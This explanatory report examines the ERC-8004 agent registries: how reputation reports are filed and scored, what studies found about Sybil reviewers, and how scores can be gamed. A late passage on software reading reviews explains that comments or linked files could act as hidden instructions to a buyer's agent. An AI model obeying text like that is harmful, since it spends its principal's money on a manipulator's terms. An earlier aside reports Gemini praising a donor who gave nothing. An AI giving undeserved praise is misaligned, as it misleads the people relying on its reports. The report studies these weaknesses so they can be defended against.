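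## How is an agent's conduct recorded and turned into a score?

Every ban or lost deposit depends on a record of what the agent did. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. According to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), it was still a draft in September 2026, although parts of it already ran on more than twenty blockchains.

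The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry lists agents and the Reputation Registry holds reports about them; both went live in January 2026. The Validation Registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, is not live. In April 2026 it ran only on test networks, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), and Singh reports that its developers have since withdrawn it for rework.

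### Registering and reporting

To list TidyTables, its principal calls a function in the Identity Registry, which creates a numbered token that the principal's wallet owns. The number, together with the blockchain and the registry's address, identifies the agent worldwide. The token can point to a registration file that gives the agent's name, a description, the web addresses where other software can reach it, and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. This file is optional, and the principal writes it. According to Ethereum's specification, the registry can tie a file to an agent but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work.

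After receiving the empty file, the firm's agent can send a report to the Reputation Registry. It might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | TidyTables' token number |
| Client | The firm's wallet address |
| Value and decimals | 0 and 0 |
| First and second tag | "quality" and "address-cleaning" |
| Endpoint | The web address the firm's agent used |
| Link and hash | A file with details, and a fingerprint of that file |

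The registry takes the client's address from the transaction, so nobody can file a report from an address they don't control (Quicknode, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, 2026).

The decimals show where to put the decimal point. In an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, an agent that was available 99.77% of the time gets a value of 9977 with two decimals. The tag determines what the number means. A value of 560 is a delay of 560 milliseconds under the tag "responseTime" and an income of $560 under "revenues". A buyer would want a low delay and might want a high income, so averaging the two values makes no sense.

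The linked file can contain a payment receipt and a reference to the task. Its hash is a short code calculated from the contents, so a reader can detect any later change. A file on an ordinary website may still disappear, and the hash can't be used to recover it. The registry stores the value, decimals and tags where other blockchain programs can read them, but it puts the link and hash only in the event log, which those programs can't read. A program that releases money to agents with high scores therefore can't check whether receipts support those scores.

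The link and tags are optional. Quicknode's explorer displays one report from the day after the launch as *Feedback #1* (2026). It gives an agent a score of 80 with no tags. Its comment, which mentions no job or payment, reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry."

If the firm later finds that its own software deleted the addresses, it can revoke the report. Only the address that filed a report can revoke it, and the report stays visible, marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a reply, so TidyTables could show that it had refunded the $2. A reply doesn't change the report's value, and the registry has no procedure for deciding which side is right.

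### Who may file a report?

The Reputation Registry prevents an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent. Anyone else can rate it without a deposit, a previous deal or proof of payment. So the principal of TidyTables can't praise the service from the wallet that owns it, but can from thirty other wallets.

Earlier versions of *ERC-8004* were stricter. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required sellers to authorise a customer's feedback when they accepted a task, and a later version still required the seller's signature. These rules kept strangers from rating an agent but let sellers avoid complaints, since TidyTables could take the $2 and withhold the signature. They did not stop Sybil identities either, because TidyTables could sign for its house customers.

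The current reporting function has no field for such a signature (Quicknode, 2026). A seller can therefore no longer block a complaint, but a rival that never bought anything can file one. Requiring a payment receipt instead of a signature would prevent this without giving the seller a veto, although a rival could still pay for one cheap job and lie about it.

### Choosing whose reports count

ERC-8004 has no official score. Singh says that participants in an early discussion feared that a single number would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever calculated it. Instead, the registry has a summary function that averages unrevoked reports from a list of reviewers. The caller must supply the list and can also select a tag.

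Suppose the firm has given TidyTables 0 and thirty house customers have each given it 100. A caller that lists all thirty-one reviewers gets an average of about 97, while one that lists only the firm gets 0. A third caller that lists ten reviewers it trusts, none of which has dealt with TidyTables, learns nothing.

Tags matter in the same way. If the empty file arrived within a second, the firm could truthfully give 100 for speed and 0 for quality. A caller that asks for both tags gets the average, 50, which doesn't accurately describe either the speed or the quality.

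The design leaves buyers to find out which reviewers are reliable. The standard's developers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that these services do not yet exist. This is hardest for new buyers, who have no past dealings to help them choose which reviewers to trust.

Many users will probably rely on a company that calculates a score for them. Quicknode's explorer averages the values under each tag it recognises separately, leaving out any that have been revoked or fall outside the range 0 to 100. Its formula also includes the number of different clients that reported, and gives less weight to wallets with little history.

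Under this formula, Quicknode removes a revoked report from the average but lowers the agent's reliability score if clients often revoke reports. An honest agent could therefore lose points because its customers withdrew mistaken complaints.

### Where the evidence comes from

The registry relies on other systems for evidence about a deal. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started, lets agents find each other, exchange messages and keep track of tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data. The firm's agent could send its address list as an A2A task or call a cleaning tool through MCP, then name the task or tool in its report. This would help a reader find the job in the parties' logs, but only if one of the parties is willing to show them.

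The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, adds a transaction number that anyone can look up. In the example, however, x402 transfers the $2 before the firm's agent sees the result.

ERC-8183, which Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) published as a draft in February 2026, keeps the payment in escrow instead. A job has four states:

1. *Open.* The client has created the job and can still reject it.
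2. *Funded.* The client has locked up the payment. An evaluator can still reject the job at this stage.
3. *Submitted.* The provider has handed in its work, and the evaluator must accept or reject it.
4. *Terminal.* The job has ended in completion, rejection or expiry.

Only the evaluator can mark a job completed, which releases the payment to the provider. If the job expires, the client gets its money back. For the address list, the evaluator could be a program that counts the lines and rejects an empty file. The evaluator could also record the hash of a document explaining its decision, and a report in ERC-8004 could refer to that document.

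The buyer no longer has to trust the seller with its money, but both now have to trust the evaluator. CryptoSlate notes that ERC-8183 does not by itself resolve disputes or show that an evaluator is trustworthy. If the firm could choose a friendly evaluator, it could receive a perfect table, have the evaluator reject it and keep the $2.

A participant in the *ERC-8183* forum discussion suggested assigning evaluators semi-randomly, favoring those who post larger stakes, so clients could not choose their evaluator in advance. An evaluator that consistently judged badly would lose its stake, but someone would still have to decide which judgments were bad.

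The Validation Registry would add another source of evidence by letting an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work and respond with a number from 0 to 100. But under Ethereum's published specification, only the agent's owner or operator can request the check, so TidyTables could request one for a table it had cleaned properly and skip it for the empty file. A buyer could insist on validation before paying, but could not request it afterwards.

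### What can the evidence prove?

Beyond the payment itself, evidence has to show whether the seller delivered anything and whether it was any good.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| x402 transaction | One address paid another a certain amount | Who controls the addresses, or what the buyer received |
| Hash of a file | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | Whether the other party ever received it |
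| Submission under ERC-8183 | The provider submitted something | Whether it meets the order |
| Attestation from secure hardware | Which code ran | Whether the result is correct |
| Test or evaluator's decision | The work passed that check | Whether the check was thorough and honest |

Even a payment can be hard to match to an agent. Several agents can share one wallet, so a receipt may show that their principal received $2 without showing which agent did the job. The Reputation Registry does not check receipts, so a client could also attach the same receipt to two reports.

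Delivery is harder to prove because either side can lie. TidyTables could record the hash of a properly cleaned table and then send the firm an empty file, or the firm could receive the proper table and deny it. A receipt signed by the firm would prove delivery, but a dishonest firm can take the table and refuse to sign. Passing the file through an evaluator avoids this problem but reveals the customer's data to the evaluator.

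Technical proofs can show how an agent produced its work. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum discussion distinguishes proof of what input an agent received from proof of what then processed it. Hashes can prove the input. Proving what processed it requires special hardware that attests which code ran, or a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. Neither kind of proof would show whether the output was accurate, so it would not reveal, for example, that a genuine model had invented a third of the addresses it supplied.

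A validator could repeat the job and compare the results, but language models often give different answers to the same request. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that ratings of earlier runs might therefore mislead buyers. Requiring identical output would be too strict for a cleaned address list, since "St" and "Street" may both be acceptable. A validator would do better to test whether the addresses exist.

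Such a test can take little work. If a third of ten thousand addresses are invented, checking ten at random will find at least one of them about 98% of the time, but if only 3% are invented, the same check will miss them all about three times in four. The method also works only where the validator can look up the right answer.

### Cheating or failure?

A test can prove that the table was bad, but not whether the seller cheated or its software failed. The person who knows the reason usually controls the logs. In ERC-8004, the buyer can write "fraud" in a tag, but that is only the buyer's opinion. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion asked for a separate standard for reporting failures, disputes and malicious behaviour. Separate categories would make reports clearer, but the buyer would still have to know which one applied.

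Repeated failures are better evidence of cheating than a single failure. If honest sellers fail independently on 1% of jobs, only about one in a thousand would fail three or more times in twenty jobs. But failures often come together, because a server that is down for an hour can spoil every job in that hour. Three failures spread over three weeks are therefore more suspicious than three in one afternoon, though bad software could still cause them.

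A cheater can also hide among honest mistakes. If it deliberately spoils one job in a hundred and accidentally fails another, it will have two failures, and more than a quarter of honest sellers will have at least that many in a hundred jobs. Cheating this rarely would gain TidyTables only $1.20 for roughly every $80 it earned honestly, so the cheating that is hardest to detect is also fairly harmless to buyers.

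A seller's response to a complaint may be more informative than the failure itself. If TidyTables refunds the $2, it gives up everything it gained by sending an empty file. An honest seller whose server crashed also has good reason to give a refund, to protect its name. A registry could therefore treat an unrefunded failure more severely than a refunded one without judging intent. This rule works less well for invented addresses, because a cheater can refund the few customers who notice and keep the money from the rest.

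### Three places to keep the records

A platform, a public ledger or the agents themselves can hold the reports.

| | Platform's private database | Public ledger | Direct reports between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read a report? | Anyone the operator allows | Anyone | The agents that receive it |
| Who can correct it? | The operator | Its author can revoke it, and others can reply | Its author, if the correction reaches the same agents |
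| Who can suppress it? | The operator | Nobody can delete it, but websites can hide it | Any agent that does not pass it on |

A platform operator can invent praise, hide complaints or delete ratings that embarrass an important customer, and outsiders may never find out. Quicknode, which has an interest in the argument because it sells access to blockchain data, gives this as a reason to use a public ledger. But an operator can use the same power to remove a false report or correct a mistaken rating. *Tempting the Agent* notes that platforms can also ask for business documents or verified payment details and suspend accounts. These checks make whitewashing harder, which a ledger alone cannot do.

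A public ledger prevents anyone from secretly deleting a report, but it also keeps false reports. If a rival falsely accuses TidyTables and refuses to revoke the report, nobody can remove it. A website that displays the records can leave the accusation out of its score, and readers can compare the website with the ledger to see what is missing.

Publishing every report also reveals information about the buyer. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can link several reports from the same client and may infer the client's trading patterns or how it works. Competitors could learn which services the market-research firm buys and when it starts a new project. The firm could use a new address for every report, but then other buyers could not tell whether its earlier reports had been reliable.

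With direct reports, only the agents that exchange the information have it. If authors sign their messages, agents that pass them on cannot change them unnoticed, but they can drop them. The main difficulty is reaching enough agents. In a market of ten thousand buyers, a firm that warns fifty of them reaches only 0.5% unless those fifty pass the warning on. A later correction may take a different route and leave some agents believing a withdrawn accusation.

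*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes a way to spread messages without a central registry, so no operator can block everyone's access. To reduce traffic, agents first broadcast a short summary and send the full text only to those who ask for it. The paper reports only simulated tests of how these messages spread.

### Trust without a long record

*Tempting the Agent* cites Hu and Rong (2025) for the argument that reputation may need support from proof, stake, validation or other constraints. A past record helps a buyer predict how an agent will behave, while a proof can show how it performed a particular job. A stake makes a cheater pay if someone detects the cheating. Validation tests the result itself. Constraints limit the damage an agent can do, so they help even when the buyer knows nothing about the agent.

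The stronger methods cost more, so ERC-8004 lets buyers choose protection according to the value at risk. Singh suggests reputation for cheap, frequent tasks and stronger checks when an error would be expensive. A cryptographic proof would make little sense for a $2 address list, but the firm could use a simple constraint, dividing the ten thousand lines into a hundred batches, paying two cents for each, and checking every batch before ordering the next.

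If TidyTables cheated on the first batch, it would gain 1.2 cents and lose 99 further batches worth 79 cents in profit. It would therefore do better to work honestly for most of the order, even if the firm never told anyone about the cheating. It might still cheat on the last batch, but would gain only 1.2 cents. A new name would not help much, since the next buyer could also start with a single batch. The method requires work the buyer can split up and check piece by piece, so it would be of little use for a legal opinion.

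## How trustworthy are the records in deployed agent registries?

A buyer who looks up an agent in the ERC-8004 registries will usually find no reports about it. The reports that do exist rarely show that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of these records. They collected every registration and report on Ethereum and on two blockchains with much lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch of the registries in early 2026 to 13 May.

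| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one report | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that filed them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reports with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

The three blockchains held about 155,000 reports in total. Ramji and colleagues cite fewer than 4,000, which is close to the count for Ethereum alone.

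### Names without services

Only about 12,000 (7%) of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid registration file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their abstract, but they counted any service that a file declared, so some of the addresses may not have worked. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file.

Most agents on BNB Smart Chain did have a valid file, but their principals had often copied the text. The description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that blockchain.

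Mass registration does not always mean that one principal is collecting names. An account linked to Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Reserving a name before the agent is ready is also legitimate, but the registry has no standard way to distinguish a reserved name from a working agent.

Reviewers rated many agents that seemed to offer no service. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file in May, and only 4,495 had a valid file that listed a service. Some customers may have found these agents through a website or an app, but it's hard to believe that customers hired 11,800 agents this way.

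### What a usable score requires

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

1. *Comparable values.* The reports behind the score measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. *Real dealings.* Each report reflects a deal between the reviewer and the agent that others can verify.
3. *Robustness.* A few dishonest reports cannot move the score as far as their author likes.
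4. *Economic soundness.* Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

A plain average of all reports meets none of these criteria. The standard's developers never recommended such an average, and they warn in the specification that Sybil identities can distort it. Xiong and colleagues agree that the registry makes reports public as promised, but buyers still lack the services meant to help them choose among reviewers.

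Even reports with the same tag may not have comparable values. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "review" for ratings out of 5 and others for ratings out of 100. If one customer gives 4 out of 5 and another gives 86 out of 100, the average of the raw values is 45, although both were satisfied. On Base, all 2,946 reports tagged "trade" had the value 0, apparently meaning "false". Including them in an average would lower an agent's score even if nobody had complained.

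If scores reflected an agent's quality, an agent that scored well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reports on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two were barely correlated (0.05). This is weak evidence on its own, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, leaving little variation to compare.

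### Reports without evidence of a deal

Almost no report cites a payment or a task. On Base, 0.6% of reports included a payment proof, and on BNB Smart Chain none did. Some reviewers might have been real customers who left out the proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched for the payments. Payments made through x402 in USDC, a digital dollar, use a particular kind of signed transfer. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base sent any such transfer during the period, and they wrote 5.1% of the reports.

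The other 95% of reports on Base therefore came from addresses with no sign of an x402 payment in USDC to anyone. Some of these reports may still be true, because a customer can pay from one wallet and file the report from another, and some services are free.

Some reviews in agent registries don't come from customers. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which their owners registered within eight hours on launch day. By April, these agents had received 980 reports, 645 of them from a single address. Most of that address's reports had tags about whether an agent was running or could be trusted, which Liu interprets as automated monitoring.

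Such reports may be accurate, but a buyer can learn little from them about whether an agent delivers good work. TidyTables would pass a check that its server responds, since it responded to the firm with an empty file. The 645 reports are about a fifth of those Xiong and colleagues counted on Ethereum in May.

### How one report can outweigh 1,552

Suppose an agent has n reports with an average of m, and someone adds one more report with the value v*. The new average is

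(n·m + v*)/(n + 1).

To move the average to a target τ, the attacker sets this expression equal to τ and solves for v*:

v* = (n + 1)·τ − n·m.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to 0 with a single report of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9), which the registry would accept because it allows any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. A single report can also raise a score. If TidyTables has only the firm's report of 0, one report of 180 gives it an average of 90.

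More honest reports do not protect the agent. The value the attacker needs to move the average by 10 points grows in proportion to the number of reports, but it would exceed the registry's limit only after about 10³⁷ reports.

The attack works only on readers who include the attacker's report. Quicknode's explorer, for example, leaves out values below 0 or above 100. Xiong and colleagues give no example of anyone using the attack. They found 764 reports on Base with values above 100, but 730 of these had the tag "revenues" and probably recorded an agent's income in dollars.

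### Would limits or a median help?

A registry could clamp values, which means treating anything above 100 as 100 and anything below 0 as 0. An attacker would then need several reports. After k perfect reports, the average is (n·m + 100k)/(n + k), so reaching the target takes

k = n·(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with ten reports averaging 70 would need 10 × 20/10 = 20 perfect reports to reach 90.

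Most agents have so few reports that clamping hardly protects them. For tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect report would raise the median agent on each blockchain to a score of 90. Five or fewer would be enough for 68% to 88% of agents.

Clamping better protects the agent with 1,552 reports, but an attacker could still lower its average from 99.9 to 90 with 171 reports of 0. Those reports would total 46 cents at the median cost on Base.

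A registry could also use the median, the middle value of the sorted reports. A single extreme report then has little effect. An attacker needs about as many reports as everyone else combined to move the median anywhere they like. For the agent with 1,552 reports, submitting that many would cost about $4.20 on Base.

If an agent has only one honest report, two false ones outnumber it. Most rated agents on Ethereum are in this position. Using Liu's data, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) found in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* that only 18 of the 628 rated agents had reports from more than one address.

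The median can also hide the victims of cheating. If a seller cheats 40 of its 100 customers, and the customers report 0 when cheated and 100 otherwise, the average is 60 but the median is 100.

### The price of a false report

Filing a report costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. One report is enough to move the median agent past a score of 90, so these are also the median costs of manipulation.

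Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a report on Base with the x402 payments that agents there received. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a report, and the mean was $16.74. They counted a payment only if it went directly to a wallet used by a single agent, so the totals understate what many agents earned. Tracing the missing payments would also bring more agents into the comparison, so the true median could be higher or lower.

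The ratio of 259 overstates the attacker's profit because it uses an agent's income of $0.70 rather than what a false report would earn. An agent with TidyTables' 40% profit margin would keep 28 cents of the $0.70, and a better score might bring in only part of that. But 28 cents would still pay for about a hundred reports, and the $1.20 that TidyTables gains by cheating one customer would pay for more than four hundred.

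The principal does not even need a new wallet for each report. On Base, one reviewer filed 1,181 reports about the same agent.

### Reviewers with the same first funder

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay the fee for a report, and the public ledger shows who sent it. If the principal of TidyTables creates thirty wallets and sends each of them a few cents from its main wallet, anyone can see the connection. Xiong and colleagues searched for such connections in five steps:

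1. For each reviewer, they found the address that first sent it the blockchain's own currency.
2. If that funder was also a reviewer, they looked for its first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain.
3. They grouped reviewers whose chains started at the same address.
4. They joined groups on different blockchains if the same address had funded both.
5. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders.

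They flagged every reviewer who shared a first funder with another, then recalculated the scores without the flagged reviewers' reports.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reports from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reports | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in the other affected agents' scores | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

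On Ethereum, removing the flagged reports lowered scores, as we would expect if many of them were false praise. The effect was larger for agents that listed a service, whose scores fell by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores, so many of the flagged reports there must have had some purpose other than praising an accomplice.

### Does a shared funder prove a shared owner?

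Crypto exchanges are the most obvious source of error. A large exchange sends withdrawals to thousands of customers from a few wallets. Two strangers who first fund their wallets from the same exchange can therefore have the same first funder. Leaving out smart contracts does not solve this, because exchanges often pay from ordinary wallets.

Xiong and colleagues do not describe removing exchange wallets, in the main text or the appendices, or report how many reviewers those wallets funded. The flagged reviewers may therefore include many unrelated people. The problem could be worst on Base, because Coinbase runs both that blockchain and a large exchange. A platform that gives its users wallets with a little money in them would cause the same error.

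Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that their use of the same exchange cannot explain. On BNB Smart Chain, twenty reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 reports about 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all the reports there, and 73% of those 21,863 reports gave a score of 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote ninety reports about three agents, and 89% of those reports gave a perfect score.

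In the clearest case, on Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund eighty wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Afterwards, 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The 90.6% probably leaves these wallets out, because the method does not count smart contracts as funders. The method would also miss a principal who funded each wallet from a different exchange. The true share of coordinated reviewers could be higher or lower than the flagged share.

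The few reports that cite a payment show how hard the flags are to interpret. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for reports without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues note that reviewers can enter anything in the payment field. But in their appendix, they trace 668 of the cited payments to real transfers into the escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents. More than 600 flagged reports must therefore cite real payments.

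Some of those reviewers may have bought from an accomplice or copied the reference number of someone else's payment. Others may be honest customers whose wallets a platform funded. Xiong and colleagues could have learned more by checking whether each reviewer's own wallet made the payment cited in the review.

Even reviewers who do work together may not be committing fraud. A monitoring company might use twenty wallets to check agents, or a developer might be testing new software. The abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". The evidence better supports the wording in *AgentValve*, which proposes a defence against Sybil identities and describes the same reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

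Xiong and colleagues did not study whether any buyer lost money by trusting a manipulated score, and they leave that question to future work.

### What other counts show

Other studies of Ethereum also found many names and few reports. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that only 67 of the first 10,000 agents listed a service, but they used Liu's data, so their study does not independently confirm his findings.

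*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an informal analysis by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, covers a longer period. It found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by 9 June and another 4% had exactly one. About 1,650 agents had at least one reviewer, close to the 1,559 that Xiong and colleagues had counted four weeks earlier.

OB-David also found that agents rarely rated each other and that most reports came from ordinary wallets. Agents can use ordinary wallets too, so people didn't necessarily write those reports. One reply on the forum objected that agents may do most of their business outside the blockchain, which such a study doesn't cover. If so, the market may be healthier than the registry suggests, but buyers still can't learn about that business from the registry.

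The number of reports seems to have grown quickly since May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reports across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Base alone had 418,959 reports, more than three times the May figure.

We can't measure the growth precisely because the two counts are inconsistent. Jin and colleagues took theirs from a public registry service, which listed 11,705 reports on BNB Smart Chain, fewer than the 29,444 counted in May. Nobody can delete a report from the ledger, so the service must count differently or have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not check the reports for evidence of a deal or for Sybil identities, so we can't tell whether the newer ones are more trustworthy.

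Payment data show that few purchases on Base lead to a report. Buyers there made 11.6 million x402 payments in thirty days. Even if every report ever filed on Base concerned a different one of those payments, fewer than 4% of the payments would have a report.

All these studies cover a single standard on public blockchains, so they provide no evidence about the private ratings that companies keep.

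### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive agents from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, state whether higher is better, and create one standard tag for overall ratings.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values. Clamp values, limit how much one reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores with many reviewers who provide evidence.
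4. Require each report to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, show separate counts of reports with and without evidence.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. Reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute goes against them, or their reports could count in proportion to what they have paid.
6. Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, limit the influence of each group, and ban reviews from wallets that share a funder with the agent's owner.

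They showed their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard and revised the paper after receiving the team's comments. They have not built or tested their proposed changes, but a few projects already use parts of them. Nuwa, a modified version of the registry, limits values to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base.

The first two changes would make the registry easier to use without requiring anyone to detect dishonesty. Requiring evidence would be far more disruptive, because by May only 853 of the 155,000 reports cited a payment or task. A strict rule would have excluded all the others, including honest monitoring. Counting those reports separately would keep them in the registry while warning buyers about them.

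A real payment does not prove a real purchase either, since the principal of TidyTables can pay itself and attach the real receipt. If reports counted in proportion to payments, the principal could gain more influence each time it paid itself with the same money. A deposit would deter this only if someone could later prove the report false.

Limiting each funder's influence would have stopped the twenty reviewers on BNB Smart Chain from supplying most of the reports there. But if the registry treated an exchange as an ordinary funder, all the customers who got their first funds from it would share one limit. If it exempted exchanges, the principal of TidyTables could fund every wallet through an exchange and avoid the limit.

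## How are false reports made, and what can expose them?

Even if every report in a registry came from a different real customer and cited a real payment, some reports would still be false. A customer may lie for money or out of spite. Software can also get a report wrong without any motive. In Zhu and colleagues' games, for example, Gemini praised a donor that had given nothing.

### Five ways to distort a record

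In the table, a signed receipt is one that the buyer signs on delivery and that includes the hash of the delivered file.

| Method | Would proof of payment stop it? | Would a signed receipt stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False praise: a customer praises bad work in return for a reward | Only if the reporter never paid | No, because the customer will gladly sign |
| False accusation: a customer receives a good table and reports an empty file | Only if the reporter never paid | It disproves a claim that nothing arrived, but not every complaint about quality |
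| Retaliation: a seller answers a complaint with a bad report about the buyer | No, because the deal was real | No |
| Silence: a cheated buyer files no report | No, though it shows that a deal has no report | No |
| Staged deal: accomplices pay each other and report good work | No, because the money really moved | No, because both sides will sign |

Missing reports distort a record even when every report in it is true. Suppose a seller cheats 20 of its 100 customers. If half of those 20 keep quiet and everyone else reports, only about 11% of the reports will describe cheating.

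The principal of TidyTables could stage deals through its thirty house customers or with another business that wants praise in return. A commission would make this more expensive, but probably not enough to deter it. With a 5% commission, thirty staged deals of $2 would cost $3, which TidyTables could recover by cheating three real buyers.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

Some Amazon sellers pay for positive reviews from people who order the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labels such a review a verified purchase because the recruit did buy the product.

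On an average day in 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these Facebook groups. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

Once a seller began recruiting reviewers, its product received nearly twice as many reviews a week, and the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating began to fall after about two weeks, but sales stayed higher for at least several weeks. This pattern doesn't prove that the reviews caused the increase in sales, because sellers may have changed other things at the same time. Sherry He and colleagues therefore also used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

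In the Amazon data, when sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for younger products. This suggests that most of the products were poor. Few were new to the site, since sellers sought fake reviews for only 94 of them in the product's first month. Bought reviews might do little harm if good new sellers used them to get started, as some economic models predict, but these findings suggest that this was not the usual case on Amazon.

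The same scheme would cost less in an agent market. An Amazon seller gives away a physical product with each review, while TidyTables would spend at most $1.20 on computing, and nothing if the reviewer didn't want the table. Its principal could also send the refund from a wallet with no visible link to the original payment.

### When software writes and reads the reviews

According to He and colleagues, Amazon's filters are more likely to catch reviews by bots or by cheap workers with limited English, so sellers pay for realistic ones. Poor English is a less useful clue now that language models can write fluent, varied reviews for almost nothing. In an agent registry, even proof that a machine wrote a review would be little evidence that the review is false, since honest customers also use software to write theirs. A filter would do better to check who paid whom and how accurate the reporter's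 earlier reports were.

Both the wording and the scores of reviews can mislead software that reads them. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it consults as text, and may confuse the two. Reid and colleagues also list sensitivity to small changes in wording among these models' weaknesses. A comment, a reply or a linked file could therefore influence a buyer's agent even if the score beside it were accurate.

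A buyer can reduce this risk by using ordinary software to calculate scores from the numbers and tags alone. If the comments matter, a separate model that cannot spend money can summarise them. The summary may still be misleading, so the buyer's agent should not treat anything in it as an instruction. These precautions do not protect against false numbers.

### Retaliation and hidden reports

A buyer who fears a bad report in return may praise a bad seller or say nothing. When people answer each other's feedback in kind, the record becomes less accurate. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, studied this problem in laboratory experiments based on feedback patterns from eBay and other sites. They found that changing how feedback flows through the system can make records more accurate, increase trust and make trade more efficient.

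One such change is to hide each report until both sides have filed or a deadline has passed. A seller can still file a spiteful report, but it can't see the buyer's report first, so it can't carry out a threat to punish only buyers who complain.

On a public ledger, each side could first file a hash of its report combined with a secret random number, then reveal the report and the number. Without the random number, the other side could work out a score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities. The side that reveals last can't change its report after seeing the other one, but it can still withhold it. The registry could publish that the side withheld its report.

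Retaliation matters only if someone checks the buyer's record. A buyer who pays in advance has little to fear from a bad report, but a firm that buys and sells under the same identity could lose customers.

### Paying reporters for honest reports

Hiding reports protects buyers who want to complain, but gives other buyers no reason to report. A market could pay for each report, but a flat fee pays the same for false reports as for true ones. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose paying reporters according to how well their reports predict another customer's report, a method they call peer prediction.

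Suppose half of all cleaning services are good and satisfy 85% of customers, while the other half are poor and satisfy 45%. These figures are known in the market, but whether TidyTables is good or poor is not. The firm has had a bad result, and another customer will report next.

1. If the firm truthfully reports a bad result, the market lowers the probability that TidyTables is good from 50% to 21%. It now expects the next customer to be satisfied with a probability of 54%.
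2. If the firm falsely reports a good result, the market raises the probability that TidyTables is good to 65%. It then expects the next customer to be satisfied with a probability of 71%.
3. The next customer reports. The firm's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the market had given to that report, so a score closer to zero is better.
4. Because the firm had a bad result, the true probability is 54%. An honest report scores 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average. A false one scores 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

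A satisfied firm also scores better by telling the truth, averaging −0.60 instead of −0.66. The market can turn scores into payments by multiplying them by a constant and adding a fixed amount. A larger multiplier increases the gain from honesty, which can then outweigh a bribe.

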